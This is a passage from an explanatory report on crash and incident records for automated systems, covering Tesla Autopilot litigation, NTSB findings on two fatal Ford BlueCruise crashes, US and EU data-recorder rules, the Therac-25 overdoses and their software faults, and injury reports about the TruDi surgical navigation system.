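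The court treated it as undisputed that McGee received no warning of the obstacles ahead. He did receive a message 66 seconds before impact that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, and another alert when Autopilot switched itself off. Tesla counts one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. The car did not record why Autopilot switched off. The software had detected a vehicle by then, so the Tahoe is a plausible reason, as is the end of the road.

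Other records supported arguments that did not depend on the last few seconds. Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. Moore testified that map data in the Autopilot computer marked the area as restricted for that feature, yet the car let McGee use it. His earlier driving data showed 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he owned the car. A strikeout disables Autopilot after repeated inattention, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. On the final trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that one of the family's experts believed a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

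These records show that Tesla's design allowed the misuse and that the company had data about it, but they can't show what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Another of the family's experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would not have picked up his phone, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without Autopilot. A complete recording of the car's software would not remove this uncertainty, because the question is about a driver's habits.

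### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages against the company of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

It is hard to tell from the verdict which part of the design contributed to the crash. The family had argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, that it monitored drivers badly, that the car should have braked or warned of the obstacles, and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about Autopilot's limits. The 33 percent figure does not separate these claims. The dispute over the snapshot may also have influenced the jury. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages but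 let the family's lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla asked for a new trial partly for this reason.

Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of all three states asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

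## Ford's BlueCruise crashes, 2024: recordings that were missing or too short

Two Fords crashed about a week apart in early 2024, and Ford helped investigators extract the data stored in the cars. One car had no recording of what its software detected before the crash, and the other had only two seconds. In the Key Largo crash, by contrast, the car had made a detailed recording, but the manufacturer failed to find it.

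Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control (keeping a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead). On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel while a camera on the steering column checks whether they are watching the road.

On the night of 24 February, one of the Fords, travelling at 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The other crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The Elantra's driver, who was getting out, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside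 the Elantra, died.

In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away before impact. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both. It attributes this failure to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol.

### What each recorder kept

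Each car had three modules that could store crash data. Each car was also in two Ford programmes, Telematic One and Telematic Two, which collect data wirelessly so that Ford can evaluate BlueCruise.

| Recorder | Main contents | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module | Speed, steering, braking | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver monitoring module | Direction of the driver's gaze, one photograph | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
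| BlueCruise module | Vehicle detected ahead, warnings, road images | Nothing | Last 2 seconds |
| Telematic One | Speed and BlueCruise status, every second | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematic Two | Changes in driver attention and alerts | Last entry 6 seconds before impact | Last entry 23 seconds before impact |

The BlueCruise module was the closest equivalent to the internal record that Uber's test car kept for its whole trip. Ford suggested that the San Antonio module had suddenly lost the power it needed to save its data. Police video shows the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had power, but the module's own supply could have been interrupted. The NTSB could not determine why the recording failed.

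Police in both cities downloaded the data from the airbag modules without Ford's help. For the other two modules, investigators needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. The NTSB writes that without this help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. The NTSB lists Ford as a formal party to the San Antonio investigation, a status that obliged the company not to withhold relevant information.

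### What the missing seconds left open

The San Antonio car's airbag module shows that automatic emergency braking was enabled but that the car never requested it. The NTSB takes this to mean that the system did not detect a hazard, but the Philadelphia data show that a car can detect a vehicle without requesting braking. In that crash, the combined radar and camera system registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The San Antonio car may have missed the Honda altogether, or it may have detected it with too little confidence to request braking. Better sensors would help in the first case, and in the second Ford could lower the confidence threshold, though that would cause more false alarms.

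Ford's account of its design fills part of this gap. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have not detected moving, because the software might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Emergency braking was therefore the only automatic system that could have slowed either Ford. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of emergency braking systems to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

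In Philadelphia, the recording started too late to show how much warning the Ford's driver had. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford in the left lane swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. If the Genesis had blocked the view of the Elantra until the last moment, even an attentive driver might have had no time to stop. Safety testers call this a cut-out scenario, and whether it happened here depends on when the Genesis left the lane.

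The module's recording begins two seconds before impact, with a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right. The Elantra was then about 209 feet ahead, so the moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, had already passed it in the next lane. The Ford's sensors tracked several objects at once, but the module stored only the one that the software treated as the vehicle ahead. It recorded nothing more until the Elantra appeared at 0.4 seconds. The NTSB therefore could not determine when the Genesis had changed lanes.

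A rough calculation (not the NTSB's) shows how much more recording investigators needed. At 71 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road needs about 365 feet to stop, a distance the Ford covered in 3.5 seconds. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which is plausible for an unexpected obstacle at night, the driver would have needed to see the Elantra about 4.5 seconds before impact. The shape of the road made it visible about 5 seconds before impact at that speed, if no other vehicle was in the way. Investigators therefore needed data from about 5 to 2 seconds before impact, and the module kept none from that period.

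The NTSB still concluded that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and begin an evasive manoeuvre. This conclusion is best supported for a driver travelling at the 45 mph limit, who could have had nearly 8 seconds of clear view. It is less certain at the Ford's actual speed, because nobody knows when the Genesis stopped blocking the view.

By design, the cars also did not record whether Ford's speed-limit-sensing cruise control was on or what limit it had detected. This feature finds the speed limit from road signs and maps and lets the driver set a speed up to 20 mph above it. The Philadelphia car's map still gave 55 mph for the work zone. If the feature was on and had read the 45 mph signs, it should have held the car to 65 mph, so it was probably either off or relying on the map. The NTSB named Ford's poor integration of this feature with BlueCruise as a contributing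 factor. That finding holds either way, because Ford let drivers leave the feature off and also allowed the 20 mph margin. But requiring drivers to keep the feature on would not help much if the car had the wrong limit.

### What the gaze data and the scene established

The driver monitoring modules worked in both cars and supplied most of the evidence about the drivers. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road" but might have glanced at the navigation screen. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Telematic Two also logged two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. From these data, the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

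The data also show why the car did not alert him again. Its software defined distraction as looking away for more than five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the timer. The software therefore classified him as attentive until the impact.

In Philadelphia, the module recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds, and it rated her as attentive with high confidence. It also stored one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, in which her left hand holds a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The photograph gave investigators a reason to check the gaze data, so they asked a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The gaze data from the crash therefore accurately recorded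 the software's conclusion, but that conclusion was probably wrong. A record of a system's internal state can mislead investigators in this way whenever no independent evidence accompanies it.

The phone evidence was weaker. Police could not download data from the Philadelphia driver's phone, and the NTSB could not obtain the phone, so the agency says only that she was "likely" using it. The San Antonio driver had a second phone with an internet-based number. Google, which owns the number, had not supplied the number's records by the time of the report, despite several subpoenas.

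Evidence from the scene and the other cars supplied some of the missing information. Tyre marks showed the path of the Genesis after it swerved. The Elantra's airbag module confirmed that the car was stationary with its engine idling. The Prius's module recorded only when the ignition was on and had no record of the crash, so investigators inferred that the car was switched off, which fits a breakdown. A stretched filament in one of the Honda's rear bulbs showed that a brake light or parking light was on when the Ford hit it. Nobody established why the Honda had stopped. It was a 1999 model, too old for investigators to download its airbag data, and its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. The NTSB said his impairment might have contributed.

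### How Ford learned of the crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on 8 March, nearly two weeks after it happened, when its staff saw the driver's post on a forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash on 4 April, a month after that crash, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The investigators had heard of it two days earlier from a state police officer, who asked whether they had experience with BlueCruise.

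The Philadelphia car began an automatic emergency call about two seconds after impact, and the call took about seven minutes to complete. The operator would have learned that a Mach-E had been in a frontal crash and that its airbags had deployed. Investigators could not confirm that the city's emergency services received the call, and Ford suggested that it might have gone to a centre across the river in New Jersey. Ford collected data about these calls through a separate programme from Telematic Two, but that data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Telematic Two had logged the car in hands-free mode 23 seconds before impact. Ford could have matched the two sets of data to identify a crash that it probably had to report, but it had designed neither programme for that purpose.

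The delay mattered to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, as well as to Ford. NHTSA says that it opened its first BlueCruise investigation on 25 April 2024, three weeks after Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash, and that it received all of Ford's crash reports through the Standing General Order, a federal reporting scheme.

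### The Standing General Order

NHTSA introduced the order in 2021. It requires named manufacturers to report a crash if partial (Level 2) driving automation was on within the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, deployed an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and now have five. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises another 2025 change, in which NHTSA stopped requiring reports on Level 2 cars if the only trigger was a tow.

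Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports on Level 2 crashes, about 85 percent of the total, according to the NTSB. The next highest totals were 99 and 60. Ford filed 35, and nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each.

These numbers do not show that Teslas crash more often per car or per mile. A company has to report only the crashes it learns about, and Tesla's cars send it crash data automatically by telematics. Telematics was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports. It was the listed source for two of Ford's 35, and the description of one of those says that the driver reported the crash. Other manufacturers also sell many cars with the technology. A study of nine of them found that 54 percent of their 2023 models could centre themselves in a lane. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not include all of these crashes.

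Telematics may not explain the whole difference. Without the reports that came through telematics, Tesla would still have filed about 415, the 17 percent that came from other sources, and that is more than four times as many as any other manufacturer. Its drivers may use the system more, its fleet may be larger, or its cars may crash more often. These explanations cannot be separated using the report counts, which do not include how many miles each company's cars travel with the automation on. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a programme designed to produce normalised figures.

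A company that collects less crash data will usually have fewer crashes to report, so the order gives manufacturers little reason to collect more. Consumer Reports (2026) proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data or monitor its cars be required to identify and report crashes. It also objected that companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the narrative of the crash. Outsiders may therefore know that a crash happened but not which software version was running.

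In May 2026, NHTSA replied that it would keep the order in its current form. It said that "notice" of a crash already includes information from any source, such as media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company therefore cannot refuse to report a crash on the grounds that it learned of it from a newspaper. But a company still won't report a crash it never hears about, and rules for AI developers could have the same weakness. NHTSA is planning a regulation to make the order permanent, which would give the public another chance to comment on its scope.

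### What the law requires cars to record

An event data recorder usually sits in the airbag control module. US law does not require one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of 2021 passenger vehicles had the capability, and a federal rule sets the minimum data recorders must store. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the minimum pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from 2 times a second to 10, which increases the readings for each measurement from about 10 to about 200. The rule still requires no data about automation. Under the new minimum, the Philadelphia recorder would have stored a longer history of the car's speed and steering, but it would not have had to store whether BlueCruise was on or what the car had detected.

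The European Union requires more. According to the NTSB, recorders have been mandatory there in new models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. They must store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before the event. The rule does not name partial automation, but the NTSB reads it as covering adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, which together make up a Level 2 system. Such a recorder would have shown whether BlueCruise was on, without Ford having to decrypt a separate module. As the NTSB describes the rule, though, recorders must store whether systems were active, not which objects they detected, so investigators might still not have been able to determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

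### Nine years of recommendations

The NTSB first asked for automation data in 2017, after investigating a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, its first case involving partial automation. It asked the Department of Transportation to define the data investigators need to understand an automated system's role in a crash. It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars and to ensure that both agencies could readily obtain the data. It also asked NHTSA for a standard reporting format and for reports of crashes and of miles driven with the automation on.

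By 2020, neither agency had taken suitable action, and the NTSB classified their responses as unacceptable. The 2021 Standing General Order met part of the request by requiring crash reports. When NHTSA proposed the longer recording time in 2022, the NTSB objected that the proposal did not adequately address the growing number of cars with partial automation. NHTSA's autumn 2024 regulatory agenda included a plan to add automation data, but the agency dropped the plan in 2025.

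In March 2026, the NTSB closed the three old recommendations as unacceptable and replaced them. In letters dated April (NTSB, 2026), it asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also asked NHTSA to add automation data to the recorder rule, including at least whether the system was available and engaged, whether it rejected an activation attempt, what alerts it gave the driver and what faults it had. The NTSB immediately classified NHTSA's response to the recorder request as unacceptable, carrying over its earlier judgment of NHTSA's years of inaction.

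A recorder that met these minimum requirements would have shown that BlueCruise was on in both cars, and police could probably have read it without Ford's help, as they did the airbag modules. But the requirements do not cover the objects a car detects or its confidence in them. Unless NHTSA had required more than the minimum, the recorder would not have shown whether the San Antonio car failed to detect the Honda or detected it and disregarded it.

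The two recommendations to Ford ask the company to improve its driver monitoring, require emergency braking to be on while BlueCruise is in use, and limit excessive speed. Neither concerns recording, and nobody formally asked Ford to find out why the San Antonio module had failed or to store more than two seconds of data.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters. In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, it added that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The missing recording from the San Antonio crash is hard to reconcile with that statement. Although it did not cause the crash, the module failed to do something Ford had designed it to do, and nobody found out why.

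NHTSA said in March 2026 that it would review the recommendations and that it had three BlueCruise investigations pending. For one of them, it had sent Ford a letter in June 2025 requesting information about the system. At that time, NHTSA (2025) knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones. In letters dated April 2026, the NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, by mid-July. In May, NHTSA decided to keep the Standing General Order, the main source of crash reports, but did not add the automatic notification that the NTSB had requested.

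## Therac-25, 1985–1987: finding a software fault by reproducing it

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died from complications, including one who already had terminal cancer. The hospitals had no record of what the machine's software had done, whereas investigators of the BlueCruise crashes had recordings from some of each car's modules. The Therac-25 ran conventional software, not AI, but it is the best-documented case of fatal software behaviour that left investigators with little recorded evidence.

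According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software. One programmer had written it over several years and left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one case tried to question him, but the parties settled first.

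### What the machine showed and stored

The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current, because a filter that evened out the beam also absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. A third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off there. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at close to full strength. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

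On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was treating a man who should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The machine stopped, and her screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet on the machine listed the number only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was too high or too low. Leveson writes that AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work.

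The dose display was misleading. It showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, because the chambers that measured the beam had received more radiation than they could register. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months after the accident. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

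Her response was reasonable given what she knew. Her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. Pauses were also routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

Operators could print the screen or the machine's settings, but the printout feature was disabled at the clinic in Marietta, Georgia, where the first overdose happened. In Tyler, a printout of the screen would probably have misled investigators, because it would have shown the correct treatment mode and a dose of 6 units. They needed to know which settings the software had actually used.

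### Wrong explanations

AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused the injuries. Its 1983 safety analysis, which may help explain this confidence, excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

After the Marietta overdose in June 1985, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) reports that Still also tried to reproduce the beam, but the safety system shut it off whenever he changed part of the prescribed treatment. His tests showed only that those changes did not cause an overdose.

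In July, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads while the display showed "no dose" after each of five attempts. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, modified the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

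The claim misled staff in Yakima, Washington, when a patient developed a striped burn in December 1985. Their machine already had the modifications, so they looked for other causes. They x-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. Slotted trays from the Therac-25 could have produced the pattern, but the hospital had already thrown them away. In February 1986, AECL wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown and kept using the machine.

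AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the March overdose and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, which an independent engineering firm then ruled out. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says AECL told him it knew of no other overdoses. The centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again, and her patient, who was being treated for skin cancer on his face, died within three weeks.

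Poor communication made the lack of records more harmful. At the time, American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such injuries. AECL did not mention that anyone had been hurt when it warned users after the Hamilton accident. Each hospital therefore tried to explain what looked like a single strange event.

### How Hager and the operator reproduced the fault

Hager took the machine out of service immediately after the second overdose. The operator remembered exactly what she had done. As in March, she had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed the "x" to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen. Rose reports that Hager and the operator stayed at the console after their colleagues had left for the weekend, retyping the prescription for hours until Malfunction 54 appeared.

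The fault appeared only when the operator edited the prescription quickly, as experienced operators do. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce it. After Hager told him that he had to type fast, AECL produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. This was strong evidence that fast editing triggered the malfunction, because the same edit was harmless when made slowly.

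Hager wrote down the procedure in *How to Produce a Malfunction 54*. The operator enters an X-ray treatment, goes quickly to the bottom of the screen, immediately moves back up, and changes the mode to electrons and the energy from 25 to 10 million electron volts. When the beam comes on, the display shows nothing for three or four seconds. The dose rate then flashes and returns to zero, although the machine has just delivered about 25,000 rads.

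Reproducing the fault also let Hager and AECL measure the dose. Hager's first reading was 804 rads, because his instrument had saturated. After adjusting it, he measured more than 4,000 rads, and AECL measured 25,000. But the dose varied enormously when other clinics simulated the fault, because the software set the initial pulse rate differently on different machines. The tests could therefore show how the overdoses happened, but not exactly how much radiation each patient had received.

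### The timing fault

The software ran several tasks at once, which shared information through common variables. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's description to the FDA, which they say leaves some questions unanswered. The main steps were these:

1. The operator typed "x" and moved the cursor to the bottom line. The keyboard task marked data entry as complete.
2. The set-up task read the X-ray mode, loaded the beam settings for it and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
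3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line. The screen now showed the correct prescription.
4. Another task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The set-up task should have noticed the edit while it waited for the magnets. But it checked for edits only while a certain marker was on, and it switched the marker off after the first of several delays.
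6. Once the magnets were ready, the set-up task checked whether data entry was complete. The mark from the first step was still there, although it meant only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point. The task moved on without reading the mode again.

The machine then fired with beam settings for X-rays and the turntable in position for electrons. The software appears not to have checked that the two matched. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks act. AECL corrected it by keeping the marker on until all the magnets were set and adding a check that the cursor was still on the bottom line.

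The older Therac-20 contained the same error but had injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it. He could not reproduce the Tyler fault at first, but after two months he found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The Therac-20's protective circuits had stopped the beam each time. Both the software error and AECL's decision to leave such circuits out of the Therac-25 were therefore causes of the Tyler deaths under the but-for test.

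### The counter overflow in Yakima

On 17 January 1987, a patient in Yakima was due to receive 86 rads, including two small exposures to check his position on film. After the film exposures, the operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the alignment. The operator switched on the beam after giving the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment. The console showed only the 7 rads from the film exposures. AECL's measurements suggest that the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads.

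Investigators could not reproduce this fault, but they had physical evidence in a film that the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another film with the turntable in the mirror position, and the two films appeared to match. AECL spent a week checking the hardware, then examined the software and found an error that could explain the accident.

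While the machine prepared for treatment, the software ran a set-up test several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. A second routine checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold no number higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, the software did not detect that the turntable was still in the mirror position and allowed the beam to come on.

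Testers could easily miss this fault. The software started its tasks every tenth of a second. If each pass took one such cycle, the check would have lapsed for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds, with nothing on the screen to show when. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

Leveson and Turner call this explanation "fairly well established". The film is evidence of the turntable's position, and the code shows how the software could have missed it, but nobody recorded the variable's value at the moment the operator gave the command. The evidence about the other accidents is weaker, as the table shows.

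| Overdose | First explanation | Software fault identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | AECL said it was impossible | Unknown |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | Faulty switch | Unknown, possibly the counter overflow |
| Yakima, December 1985 | "Cause unknown" | Unknown |
| Tyler, March 1986 | Electric shock | Timing fault |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Timing fault, after Hager reproduced it | Timing fault |
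| Yakima, January 1987 | Beam on with the turntable in the mirror position | Counter overflow |

Rose states that the counter overflow caused the Hamilton overdose and both Yakima overdoses. An FDA official also thought it had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, and the two Yakima patients had burns with similar stripes. But Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can determine which software errors were involved in the first three accidents. Their conclusion is safer because undiscovered errors could have produced similar injuries.

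### The case for audit trails

In March 1987, the machine's users asked AECL for a printed audit trail, a record of what the machine had done, to help them diagnose faults. AECL replied that the computer did not have enough memory. This may have been true, since the computer had 32K of memory. Leveson (2017) accepts in *The Therac-25* that the technology of the time limited audit trails. But Leveson and Turner argue that engineers should design systems from the beginning with ways to get information about errors, such as software audit trails.

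Their reason is that software sits between sensors and moving parts, so investigators can always blame a software error on a brief hardware failure. Without a record of the software's internal state, they cannot tell whether a sensor gave the wrong reading, the software gave the wrong command, or a part failed to respond to the right one. In Hamilton, AECL blamed a switch even though it had found no fault in the switch. After the first overdose in Tyler, a record of the turntable's position and the beam settings at the moment of firing could have exposed the mismatch between them.

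Leveson and Turner also warn against fixing one error and assuming the system is safe, because "There is always another software bug." After Hager's discovery, AECL told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up, and the machine stayed in use while the company and the FDA negotiated a longer list of changes. Nine months later, the counter overflow injured the last patient. An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented that overdose too if AECL had installed them by then. The planned changes included a circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software, which could protect patients from errors that nobody had found. In February 1987, at the request of American and Canadian regulators, AECL told hospitals to stop routine treatment until it had made the machine safe.

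Hager could reproduce the fault without an audit trail because the operator remembered her keystrokes and repeating them at the same speed triggered it again. This method failed in Yakima, where the fault depended on timing that no operator could see or deliberately repeat. It is also less reliable for a language model, which may answer differently each time it receives the same input.

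## The TruDi surgical navigation system: injury reports that do not show a cause

The public evidence about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, is much thinner than the evidence Hager had about the Therac-25. It consists mainly of short reports to the FDA and allegations in two lawsuits by patients who had strokes.

### What TruDi does

Sinus surgeons work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, and often cannot see what is behind the bone in front of them. TruDi shows them an instrument's position on a CT or MRI scan taken before the operation. According to FDA clearance documents reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the system tracks a magnetic sensor in the tip of the TruDi curette, a scraping tool, and updates the display in real time. A second tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for head movement. In bench tests, TruDi's probe had an average error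 of no more than 2 millimetres.

In September 2021, Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced TruSeg and TruPath, two machine-learning additions to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy on the scan and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

According to Acclarent, these features interpret the scan, while the older tracking system locates the instrument. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave the wrong location for an instrument, which could happen without machine learning. But the features came in a new software package, and changing one part of a program can break another. A mislabelled scan could also mislead a surgeon about what lies next to the instrument's tip, even if TruDi shows the tip in the right place.

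Acclarent recalled instruments for location errors both before and after the change. In March 2019, it began recalling three lots of suction instruments because calibration faults made the system display the wrong tip orientation, according to a copy of *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* published by AI Analytics (2020). In November 2021, six weeks after announcing the new features, it recalled 1,543 suction instruments for incorrect calibration, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* (2021).

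A third recall, in September 2023, involved software version 2.3.1, which displayed the curette's tip in the wrong place. This could lead to cerebrospinal fluid leaks, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention machine learning. The recall is therefore good evidence that a software change could misplace an instrument on the screen, but not that the machine-learning features did so.

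### The count before and after

Reuters investigated the reports, which nobody has confirmed, in a February 2026 article republished by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the about three years TruDi was on the market before the 2021 change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In one report, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull.

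Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Integra is right that a report does not prove a cause, but many of the reports allege more than that TruDi was in use. A report that the screen showed an instrument in the wrong place alleges a malfunction, even if nobody has tested the claim.

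Reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years (fewer than three a year) to 100 in about four years (about 25 a year). To tell whether the rate of reports per operation also rose, investigators need to know how many operations used TruDi in each period. The rate did not change if the yearly number of operations also rose ninefold, but it more than quadrupled if that number only doubled. The FDA's reports do not include the number of operations, just as carmakers' crash reports do not include miles driven with the automation on.

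Reporting habits may also have changed. The 2023 recall notice asked customers to report any problems with the curette, and a surgeon who has just read such a notice is more likely to report an error that would have seemed minor before. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. But hospitals may have missed or failed to report some errors, and nobody knows whether this happened more often before or after 2021.

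Even a reliable rise in the rate would not show that the machine-learning features were the cause. Acclarent's instruments and other software could have changed over the same period, and the published reports include no recording of what TruDi displayed during each operation. The count is still a good reason to investigate.

### How a report reaches the FDA

For decades the FDA collected these reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. The reporting duties below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, its *Attachment C* on manufacturers, and the federal rule reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 803.10*.

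| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that require action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
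| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or other treatment facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other treatment facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals had no such reporting duty at the time of the Therac-25 accidents. A hospital now normally reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, which then reports it to the FDA, so the public often sees the manufacturer's account of the injury. The reporting rule does not count doctors' own offices as treatment facilities.

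A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if its device "may have caused or contributed" to it. This low threshold suits an early warning system, because a company that waited for proof would report too late. Filing a report is therefore not an admission of fault.

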